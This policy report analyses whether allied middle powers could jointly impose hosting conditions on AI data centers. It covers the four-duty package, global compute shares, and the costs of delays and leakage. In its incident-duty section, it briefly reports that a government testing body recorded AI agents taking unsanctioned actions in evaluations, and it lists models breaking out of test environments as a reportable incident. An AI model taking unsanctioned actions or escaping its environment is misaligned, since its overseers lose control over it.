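# Common conditions on AI data centers among allied host countries, and their place in international compute governance

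## What would common hosting conditions be, and why would allied countries want them?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that train AI models and run them for customers. Most of the world's advanced AI chips are in the United States and China, but American companies also run or rent large sites in Europe, Canada and East Asia, and plan more. The host state is the country where a site is located. A hosting condition is a requirement the host state places on building or running the site, such as telling the authorities how many chips are installed or letting an inspector in. Conditions become common when several host states adopt the same ones, so that a company that fails to get a waiver from one government cannot get it from another.

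Most of these hosts are middle powers, advanced economies with weight in AI markets or supply chains but no company at the frontier of AI development. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that they must govern models that others build, and can neither license nor tax the builders. A large data center changes this somewhat, because its owner has buildings, staff and expensive equipment within reach of the host's courts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, makes the same point about bargaining power, arguing that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into its territory than with one that serves its citizens from abroad.

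### How a data center comes to stand abroad

Several companies usually share one site. In September 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a British project called Stargate UK with the chip designer Nvidia and with Nscale, a London company that builds and runs data centers. OpenAI said it would explore taking up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. The partners named only one site, Cobalt Park in the north-east of England. OpenAI planned to lease the chips through Nscale, according to Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs*. In such an arrangement, a landlord may own the land, while the data center company runs the building and rents out the chips, and the tenant supplies the model. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone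 with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model.

Nscale would have been the operator here, the company that runs the data center, and OpenAI the developer, the company that trains or serves models on the chips. At other sites, one company does both. The distinction matters when drafting rules because the operator knows how many chips are running and who rents them, while the developer knows what the chips are computing.

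The operator's nationality also matters. International law lets a state regulate activity on its territory and the conduct of its nationals abroad, including companies. Both Britain and the United States can therefore claim authority over a data center in Essex run by an American company. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, gathered public reports on 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that 18 percent of them, or 48 percent by investment value, had American operators. The estimate is rough, because data collection ended in 2024 and the researchers couldn't identify an operator for more than half of the projects, but it suggests that overlapping jurisdiction is common among the larger sites. If the two governments' demands conflict, the outcome depends on their enforcement powers, existing agreements and the company's cooperation.

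Training and serving place different demands on a site. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, ties many thousands of chips together on a single job that can run for months. Developers can do it almost anywhere that can supply the large amount of electricity it needs. Serving a model, or inference, means answering users' requests as they arrive. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) treats serving as sensitive to latency, the delay between a request and its answer, and training as far less tied to a location. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think latency matters little for most present uses but expect it to matter more for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. They also say that privacy and data laws keep some work inside a country's borders.

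Host states therefore have the most leverage over serving, which has reasons to stay near customers, and the least over very large training runs, which a safety regulator would most want to see. A site's use can also change. In the financial model behind their paper, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that new chips are first used for training and later for serving, so a government that wrote rules for a "training site" could later find that the site was being used for serving.

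### The bargaining problem

Suppose an American cloud company wants to build one large data center abroad and is considering three allied countries, Arland, Belmark and Corvia. All three governments would like to inspect very large training runs and be told of serious incidents. The company tells Arland's minister that Belmark has not asked for inspections, and the minister, who has promised the region jobs, drops that condition. The company then tells Belmark what Arland has conceded and questions whether incident reports are necessary either. Belmark gives up both conditions. Corvia, approached last, offers a fast grid connection and sets no conditions, and Arland matches the offer. The company builds its data center without any of the duties the three governments wanted, although it would still have built one if all three had insisted on them.

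The ministers acted reasonably. If only one government insists on conditions, it loses the investment and gains little safety, because the company trains the same model in a neighboring country and sells it back across the border.

Suppose the site in Arland is worth $40 million more to the company than the next best site, in Belmark, and $200 million more than the best site outside the three countries. If Arland alone imposes conditions that cost the company $100 million, the company will be $60 million better off moving to Belmark. If all three countries impose them, Arland is still $100 million better for the company than anywhere outside, so it stays. But if the conditions cost $250 million, the company will leave the group altogether. This is leakage, the move of planned AI capacity to places that do not apply the conditions. Common conditions end competition among the allies but not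 from other countries.

Governments compete for AI data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list discounted electricity and faster planning approval in Britain's "AI Growth Zones", pre-permitted sites in France, and low-tax energy and fast-track permits in the Nordic countries. They also think host governments have more bargaining power than they realize. Companies care most about how soon a site gets power, so a government that can shorten its approvals can ask for something in exchange.

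Stargate UK gives some idea of how companies apply this pressure. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 and told the trade publication ITPro, in *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*, that it would proceed "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. Bill McCluggage, a former senior technology official in the British government, suggested to Computer Weekly that the pause might be meant to press ministers for clearer support. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called the complaint about regulation "laughable", given the rules elsewhere in Europe.

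The Stargate case is weak evidence about safety rules, because the regulation in dispute was largely copyright, and McCluggage also pointed to OpenAI's coming share sale and to rising infrastructure costs. Electricity alone can hold a project back. When Microsoft left another Nscale project, at Loughton in Essex, in October 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reported that grid power there had been delayed to the 2030s. The Stargate case does show that a developer will publicly name regulation as one of its conditions for investing.

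### The common package

Whether allied countries could maintain common conditions depends on what those conditions are, so this report uses a specific package as a test case. The package has four duties: reporting, security standards, incident notification, and inspection or evaluation access for very large training runs. As of November 2026, no known group of allied states applies it, and the numbers in the four duties below are illustrative.

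Operators must register any cluster of more than, say, 10,000 advanced chips with the host country's authority before switching it on. Every quarter they report the number and type of chips, their power draw, and the name of any customer renting more than a tenth of them. From these records a government knows who could carry out a large training run on its soil, but not whether anyone has. Richardson and colleagues draw on earlier work that has operators keep such records and check AI companies' claims about how they use chips.

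The security condition requires an independent auditor to confirm, before the first customer moves in, that only vetted staff can enter the chip halls and that no single employee can copy model weights out of the building. Brookings lists model weights, chips, proprietary software and training data among the assets at risk in an overseas site. Governments are closer to agreement on security than on the other conditions. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which came out of Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (Anews, 2026) describes it as an agreement to protect sensitive technologies and the infrastructure that advanced AI needs. The signatories were concerned about theft or illicit transfer to "hostile actors", as quoted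 in *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* (Korea JoongAng Daily). A pledge to protect technology does not specify which security measures the operator of a particular data center must take.

Under the incident duty, the operator or the developer notifies the host within 72 hours of a theft of weights, a disappearance of chips, or an episode in which a model breaks into systems outside its test environment. The host then passes the notice on to the other members. Schwab and colleagues cite accounts from July 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action in ten evaluation runs. Britain has since begun to consider a legal duty to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). In the countries that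 Schwab and colleagues studied, incident reports mostly go through channels that governments set up for other purposes, and the duties tend to fall on companies that use AI, which the older rules already covered.

Inspection and evaluation access is the most demanding part of the package. It would apply above a compute threshold, the amount of computation at which a legal duty begins. The package could use the threshold in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer planning a larger run would tell the host before starting it, inspectors would compare the operator's records with what the developer declared, and independent evaluators would test the finished model before its release. Existing law requires much less. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the European Union places a binding evaluation duty on a model's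 developer, and nearly all the evaluation bodies they identified lack the power to act on their results.

Political support for testing has grown faster than the law. In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its endorsers want mandatory testing before release, sufficient access for independent evaluators, shared reporting of serious incidents and common standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia endorsed it, but Britain was not on the list at the launch. Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), noted that the text is not binding and sets no technical thresholds.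 The call's aims overlap with three of the package's four parts, but its endorsers addressed companies as model developers and governments as standard setters, while the package would reach the same companies through the data centers they use.

### Building, buying and hosting together

The best-known call for middle powers to join forces had come eight months earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, declared the old rules-based order over and argued that "the middle powers must act together". In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) said that a middle power that deals one-to-one with a hegemon negotiates "from weakness", and that such countries end up competing "to be the most accommodating". He was speaking of states, and chiefly of trade and security, but his description also closely fits Arland, Belmark and Corvia when they deal with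 a cloud company that has a shortlist. Carney also mentioned AI, where he wanted like-minded democracies to avoid a forced choice "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the largest cloud companies).

Countries can act together on AI in quite different ways, and one is to build it jointly. In *Capability club*, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposed that the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and others pool research and give each other access to publicly funded computing sites. Canada took a similar step in October 2026 when it joined Europe's supercomputing network, as BetaKit reported in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*.

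Countries can also act together as buyers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues for binding and reciprocal public procurement, which would guarantee suppliers customers in fields such as transport and health care. *Import Imperatives*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, argues for a framework under which middle powers import advanced AI.

Setting conditions on hosting would cost members less than either, since companies pay for the data centers. It would require more discipline, because each member must be willing to let an investment go to a partner, or to nobody, to uphold the rule. Support for it is also less certain. ECFR's proposal, from early 2026, described most middle powers as uninterested in joint regulation and advised starting with development. The September call suggests that interest has grown since, at least in testing and incident reports. In October, Britain and Canada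 renewed a partnership on AI security and promised to work on interoperable standards and explore coordinated evaluations. None of the commitments in the text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer printed as *Great Britain*, concerns the terms on which a data center may operate.

It is also unclear how the US government would view common hosting conditions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favor common transparency and incident-reporting standards among democracies, partly because companies would otherwise face different rules in each country. They also suggest that preferential access to American chips could give partners a stake in shared security provisions for data centers. Brookings, however, counts a host country's leverage over the data centers on its soil as a risk to the United States. Even if Canadians regard an inspector as a safeguard, an American official may see a foreign government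 gaining access to a strategic asset.

Would the host countries keep to common conditions if a company offered one of them a large investment to waive them? And would the conditions help a wider regime of compute governance? Compute governance means using control over AI chips, or information about them, to govern how AI develops. The answers to the two questions could differ. Hosts might enforce all four conditions on too few chips to affect the course of AI, while a looser agreement that covered only reporting might still produce records that a later treaty between larger powers could use.

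## How much of the world's AI compute do these countries host?

The United States hosts roughly three quarters of the world's AI compute, the combined capacity of advanced AI chips. China hosts about a tenth, and all other countries share the rest.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI compute in 2025 at around 75 percent and the EU's at under 5 percent. Early in 2026, ECFR put the United States and China together at around 90 percent. In *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, estimated from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, compared with about 10 percent in ECFR's estimate.

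The gap probably comes from the different methods, because other countries don't seem to be catching up. According to Epoch figures reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, the United States received 60 to 63 percent of new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates that Europe, including Britain and Norway, has roughly 5 percent of the world's AI compute, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025. Most of this compute is in the Nordic countries, so Britain, France, Germany and the rest of the continent together have less than 2.5 percent of the world total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than a single site in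 New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic.

Subtracting Europe's 5 percent from the 18 percent leaves about 13 percent for Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, the Gulf states, South-East Asia and everywhere else. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different counts. South Korea's share is probably small, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major concentration of AI chips operating there or in Australia as of June 2026. *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026), from the economics newsletter Apricitas, provides some indirect evidence on Canada and Japan. Investment in computers was still below its 2022 high in Canada and Britain, and showed no rapid acceleration in Japan or the EU.

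### How researchers arrive at these figures

Chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. They divide the operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit but cautions that it ignores memory and software, which also determine how useful a chip is.

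One way to estimate national shares is to add up the large clusters that have been publicly reported. The Federal Reserve (2026) used such data from Epoch and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because they covered only verified systems. Such counts also tend to miss small installations, which may be why the older figures show such small shares for countries outside the United States and China.

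Customs records should pick up more of the small shipments, but chips can move again after they arrive. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Some chips that appear to be in Malaysia may therefore be running in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

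The choice of unit also changes the ranking. China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 percent of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill. Europe 2031 gives China 11.5 percent of the total in gigawatts but about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Counts of buildings understate the American lead. The United States has 5,427 data centers, or 45 percent of the world's total, according to work by the insurer Allianz Trade reported in The Asset. Its share of capacity in hyperscale data centers, the very large ones run by big cloud companies, was 54 percent in 2025, according to a Synergy Research Group estimate cited by Richardson and colleagues. But most data centers do ordinary computing, so Dublin's place among the world's largest hyperscale markets in Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again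 as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) is weak evidence of how many AI chips Ireland has.

If a host country drafts a condition with a reporting threshold in megawatts, it will count an older, less efficient site as larger than a new one with the same computing power.

Even totals in gigawatts are hard to compare. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts. Europe 2031 assumes about 30 gigawatts of AI data center capacity at the start of the same year. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent to the power that chips and servers draw, which explains only part of the difference. A share is meaningful only if both numbers come from the same count, since 1.5 gigawatts is 5 percent of 30 gigawatts but 15 percent of 10 gigawatts.

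Shares also go out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the past twelve months make up about 60 percent of all computing power ever sold. If a country has 5 percent of the existing stock and gets 2 percent of the next year's chips, its share would fall to about 3 percent by the end of that year.

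### Who owns and runs the chips

A country can host many chips and own few of them. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate what a country's companies do from what happens on its territory. They count nine positions in the AI supply chain held by Swiss companies, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are on Vietnam's territory. Liu and Turobov argue that neither a link through companies nor a link through territory gives a government control by itself.

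Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most of the frontier developers Epoch AI looked at do not own the chips they train and run their models on. Users may also be in a different country from the chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their compute by renting chips in data centers abroad.

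Richardson and colleagues searched for projects in 193 countries. They first asked an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", then checked the results by hand. Their sample contains 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. Few projects disclose their chips, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

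American companies operated 18 percent of the projects in the whole sample, and 48 percent by value. Among projects with a reported AI use, those shares were 27 and 56 percent. Companies from the host country operated 11 percent of the whole sample by value, and Chinese companies 5 percent. The researchers could not identify an operator for the remaining 36 percent, some of it in projects still at the planning stage, so the American share by value could be anywhere from 48 to 84 percent. A search for "sovereign" projects may also have found too many government-backed ones and too few ordinary cloud sites.

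Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's compute the US government could claim some authority over. They added the 54 percent of hyperscale capacity on American soil to 48 percent of the other 46 percent, which gives 76 percent. With Epoch's newer figures for AI chips, the same method gives about 82 percent, assuming American companies run 56 percent of the AI compute outside the United States and China (72 percent plus 56 percent of 18 percent).

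Because of this concentration, a common reporting form would cover much of the host countries' AI compute through a handful of companies. The drawback is that those companies would also know what each government had offered.

### What exists and what is only planned

Most of the large projects in the candidate countries are still plans. The table lists the main ones with their last known status. A gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a typical nuclear power plant.

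| Host | Project | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Stargate UK, up to 8,000 chips and perhaps 31,000 later | Paused by OpenAI in April 2026 |
| Britain | Nscale's site at Loughton | Microsoft withdrew in October 2026; grid power delayed to the 2030s |
| Britain | A site of more than 500 megawatts | Forecast for 2031 |
| EU | AI Gigafactories, a program for sites with up to 100,000 chips | No construction as of June 2026 |
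| France, Portugal | Gigawatt-scale sites | Forecast for 2031 |
| Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Romania | Sites of more than 500 megawatts | Forecast for 2031 |
| Canada | 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW | Announced |
| South Korea | 3 GW and 1 GW | Announced |
| Japan | Sites of several hundred megawatts | Planned |
| Norway | A site of more than 500 megawatts | Forecast for 2031 |
| Australia | A gigawatt-scale project and sites of several hundred megawatts | Planned |
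| India | 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW | Announced |

The forecasts and most of the announcements in the table come from Europe 2031, which expects Europe to reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031. France would have 37 percent of that. Europe 2031 assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced, but acknowledges that some projects may fail.

Past projects give some idea of the risk. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, for 12 percent of the projects in their sample. The rate was 27 percent in Ireland, 25 percent in France and the Netherlands, and 18 percent in Japan. These rates may be underestimates, since some projects were very new and the press may have missed quiet cancellations.

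By December 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, already had an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in operation, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Stargate UK would have had less than a third as many chips even at full size.

### What a coalition would cover

The smallest plausible coalition is Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU, counting the EU as one host. Together they must host less than the 18 percent of AI compute that is outside the United States and China. If Canada, Japan and South Korea host between a quarter and a half of the 13 percent that is also outside Europe, the coalition has about 8 to 11 percent of the world total, or slightly less after leaving out Norway, which isn't in the EU. This range is a guess, but even 18 percent would leave more than four fifths of the world's AI compute outside the coalition.

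These countries' share would not be very different by 2031. Europe 2031 forecasts about 373 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide. Adding the large Canadian and South Korean projects to its forecast for Europe without Norway gives about 27 gigawatts, or 7 percent of the total. The sum leaves out Japan and smaller projects elsewhere, but it assumes that every project it includes goes ahead.

The five hosts have 7 to 11 percent of the world's compute. They could apply the reporting, security and incident duties to sites on their own territory, but they could not see most frontier training. Much of what they did see would have little to do with frontier AI because, as Epoch AI points out, most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Epoch adds that this could change within a few years as those developers grow.

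Inspectors in the host countries could still find training runs above California's legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, although the largest runs would take place in the United States. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak in a number format commonly used for training. A site with 31,000 such chips, the most that OpenAI considered for Stargate UK, would reach the threshold in about three months. A cluster of 10,000 chips, the illustrative size for registration in the common package, would need more than nine months. The New Carlisle site in the United States, which Epoch AI puts at 818,000 H100-equivalents, could do it in less than four days if all of it worked on one job.

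A second version of the coalition adds Australia and the Nordic countries. Denmark, Finland and Sweden are already in the EU, so the new members would be Australia, Norway and Iceland. Norway matters most because Europe 2031 projects that it will have 9 percent of Europe's AI compute by 2031. The coalition's total for that year would rise to about 29 gigawatts, or 8 percent of the world's AI compute, not counting Australia. Companies could no longer avoid the rules in Sweden by building across the border in Norway, but the coalition would have no more authority over American sites.

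Adding India would bring in another 5 gigawatts of announced projects, for a total of about 34 gigawatts, or 9 percent. India would add more planned capacity than Norway, and the conditions would then apply in a country where developers may want to build to serve a very large market. They would still not apply in the Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have announced 8.5 gigawatts, more than the 7.6 gigawatts of large projects in Canada and South Korea combined.

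## Would companies simply build elsewhere?

If the hosts agree on common conditions, a company can still build outside the coalition. Leakage is the share of AI compute planned for the coalition that companies build elsewhere because of the conditions. A site that a company would have built in Texas anyway doesn't count. If companies had planned 10 gigawatts in the coalition and the conditions lead them to build 1 gigawatt of that elsewhere, leakage is 10 percent.

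A company could instead build a gigawatt of capacity in the United States, the Gulf, India or Southeast Asia. It could also move only part of its work, for example by serving European customers from Europe but training its models in a country that doesn't inspect training runs. How much companies move depends on how burdensome the conditions are and how good the alternatives are.

### What a delay costs

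Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They did not include Japan. The hypothetical site uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, and a large cloud company pays for it out of its own profits.

The researchers added up the costs of construction, chips, electricity, staff and taxes over twelve years of operation. They assumed that an hour on one chip initially sells for $10, that this price falls as newer chips appear, and that customers use 70 percent of the available hours. At the end of the twelve years, they valued the site at eight times its average annual earnings. They discounted future sums by about 6 percent a year after inflation, because money that arrives later is worth less. They estimated the life-cycle value of an American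 site at about $10 billion.

They then changed one assumption at a time to see how much of that value the site would lose.

| Change at a 100 MW site in the United States | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
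| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delays are expensive because the site would earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reached full capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A company that chooses Germany over the United States already accepts an 18-month delay, which costs several times as much as server tariffs would.

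These estimates are rough. Much of the relevant information is proprietary, and the researchers have only moderate to low confidence in their timelines outside the United States. For the Indian grid they relied mainly on two projects by one company. They left out the early search for land and permits, which can be slow. The estimated cost of a delay also rises unevenly with its length. A one-year delay costs less than twice as much as a six-month one because the model counts cash year by year, and a slightly longer delay can push the purchase of chips into the next year.

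Analysts at the consultancy CRA (2025) put a much lower value on speed. They estimated that a large cloud company would pay almost 25 percent more for energy to open a year sooner, whereas Phillips-Robins and colleagues think companies should be willing to pay at least double. CRA's figure of $450 per kilowatt comes to $45 million for 100 megawatts, less than a tenth of the loss in the table. The estimates probably differ because they cover different kinds of data center. CRA assumed a capital cost of about $12 million per megawatt, and the Carnegie figures imply several times that for a site full of new AI chips. An idle month costs more when the chips are more expensive, so offering speed probably gives a host country more leverage with AI companies than with operators of ordinary data centers.

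### What the common package would cost

Suppose the four duties in the common package cost the operator of a 100-megawatt site $20 million a year. Over twelve years that is $240 million, more than the operator would lose from a three-month delay but less than it would lose from a six-month one.

The $240 million still has to be discounted, because the delay losses are in today's money. At the same 6 percent rate, the twelve payments are worth about $168 million today, slightly less than the loss from a three-month delay. If the duties continue after the twelfth year, the site will also be worth less at that point, by eight times $20 million, or $160 million. That is about $80 million in today's money, which brings the total to almost $250 million before tax. A $20 million annual duty should therefore bother a company about as much as opening three or four months late.

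The actual cost could be much lower. A reporting office with 20 employees at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, or about $34 million over twelve years after discounting. Waiting 17 days for an official's signature would cost the company about the same amount. Reporting and incident notification are cheap as long as nobody has to approve the reports before the site can open. Registration costs almost nothing if it takes effect when the authority receives the form.

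Security could cost more, because the package requires an audit before the first customer moves in. The company loses about $120 million if the auditors arrive when the building is finished and take two months, but it may lose nothing if they inspect the site in stages during construction.

The cost of inspecting large training runs is harder to estimate. Comparing an operator's records with a developer's declaration shouldn't take much work, but testing a model before release can delay the release. Since a developer can serve one model from many data centers, a month's delay could cost it far more than opening one site late. Developers may also worry about revealing trade secrets to foreign inspectors. Of the proposed conditions, inspection gives them the strongest reason to train elsewhere.

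In Texas, a reporting duty also delayed projects. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers waiting to connect to the state's main grid and told regulators to finish it before any of those projects moved forward. Developers had to disclose their expected power and water use, their public subsidies and the owners of each project. The grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the state's record peak demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

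ERCOT had already planned to check applications while it studied their effect on the grid. The governor's order required the check to come first, and ERCOT expected it to take several months, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. The regulators lacked explicit authority to require some of the information they wanted and had to rely on voluntary statements, according to Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026). The law firm, which has founded a trade association for Texas data centers, reported that industry groups were willing to comply.

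Companies could also avoid the audit. It didn't apply to data centers that generate their own power, or to those in parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). A legal note published the day after the order, Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), advised developers who needed power quickly to consider starting up without going through ERCOT. These developers, who had already put up $50,000 per megawatt to join the grid study, were trying to avoid the wait more than the disclosures.

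Host governments can use the same preference to their advantage. If British officials shortened a project by three months in exchange for the common package, the company would gain about $178 million and pay about $168 million. If they shortened it by six months, the company would gain much more than it paid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest fast-track reviews for projects that meet a government's criteria, such as clean energy or payment for grid upgrades, and a host could add the four duties to those criteria. Britain's AI Growth Zones are supposed to bring grid connections forward by up to five years, which leaves a lot of room for such a bargain.

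But a minister can only speed up the steps that the government controls. Buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and faster paperwork won't shorten that wait. A competing country may also offer the same speed without conditions.

### How good are the alternatives?

The United States has by far the most room. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of American data center capacity to come online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). That is more than the roughly 27 gigawatts that Britain, Canada, South Korea and the EU may reach together by 2031.

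Getting power can be slow in the United States too. New data centers in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, as long as in Germany. Many developers install gas turbines on site instead, which can save a year or more, but turbines are scarce too. GE Vernova, a leading maker, reports that buyers have already taken everything it can supply up to the end of 2028.

Local opposition is also growing, although estimates of its effect differ widely. Companies canceled at least $260 billion of data center investment in 2026 after sustained local opposition, about half of it between July and September, according to data from the research service Heatmap Pro cited in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts the investment halted in those three months at only $64 billion.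 SemiAnalysis checked local moratoriums against individual projects and found three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, that were likely to be late.

The estimates cover different stages of a project. Opponents can most easily stop an early proposal, and a moratorium usually exempts sites that already have permits. Of the 38 gigawatts due in 2027, 22 are already under construction. Opposition could therefore make the United States less attractive for projects that start now without much affecting what opens in 2027. Developers may also move a canceled project to a neighboring county.

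State governments have made building in the United States less predictable. In January 2025 the Texas environmental agency approved ten gas turbines for OpenAI's Abilene site in eleven days. In August 2026 Governor Abbott told the same agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. It was reviewing applications again by mid-November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). But the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants construction to stop until the state passes laws to protect residents, according to The Insider's *После выборов регулирование дата-центров в США стало политикой штатов*.

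In July, New York paused state permits for data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). Utility Dive reported that the halt can last up to a year. A company can budget for a duty of $20 million a year, but not for a halt of unknown length. Hosts with stable conditions could attract some of the projects that American states turn away.

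The Gulf looked like the strongest competitor before 2026. In the Carnegie model, a site in the Emirates was worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States, or about $350 million, mainly because the government can direct state-owned utilities to supply it quickly. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes took two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates cloud region offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The same article cited the Uptime Institute, which called them the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments.

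Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the conflict could affect the Emirates' advantage. In their short-war scenario, a six-month delay, higher shipping costs and war insurance leave a site there worth 1.7 percent less than an American one. A prolonged war widens the gap to 7.8 percent and drops the Emirates from first place to sixth. Both scenarios may understate the cost of insurance, which they put at 0.5 or 1 percent of capital spending a year. The researchers also cite an estimate, made after the fighting began, of $5 million for $100 million of cover, or 5 percent, although that price may not last and a company might insure only part of its site.

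A company might still accept the risk more readily for training, which it can restart from a saved copy, than for a bank's payment system. But the Gulf states have much less electricity than the other alternatives. Together they generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 1,900 in India and 4,300 in the United States. Companies also need American permission to send advanced chips to the Gulf.

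To compete for data centers, India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators that serve customers around the world. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about three times the discounted cost of the common package in the example above. As of June 2026, India had not put the tax holiday into effect, and American companies would still owe US taxes on their global profits. India is also slow to connect sites to the grid, with a wait that the researchers estimate at 39 months. Colt took six years to open a data center in Mumbai after buying the land.

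The reported wait for a grid connection is under three years in Malaysia, five to seven in Britain, and more than five in the Kanto region around Tokyo. A developer with customers in Japan could therefore get power much sooner in Malaysia, with or without hosting conditions.

### What has to stay and what can move

Local customers may be worth more to a company than the money it would save by leaving. In the Carnegie model, a 5 percent rise in revenue increases a site's value by about 8.5 percent. At that rate, 1 percent more revenue adds about $170 million to the site's value, enough to pay for the entire $20 million annual duty. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume the same revenue in every country, but when they checked cloud prices for an older generation of chips, prices in most countries were within a 10 percent band and those in South Korea were 23 percent higher. A company could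 lose more by moving away from Korean customers who pay such prices than by accepting the conditions. However, the prices were for serving models, and new data centers could lower them.

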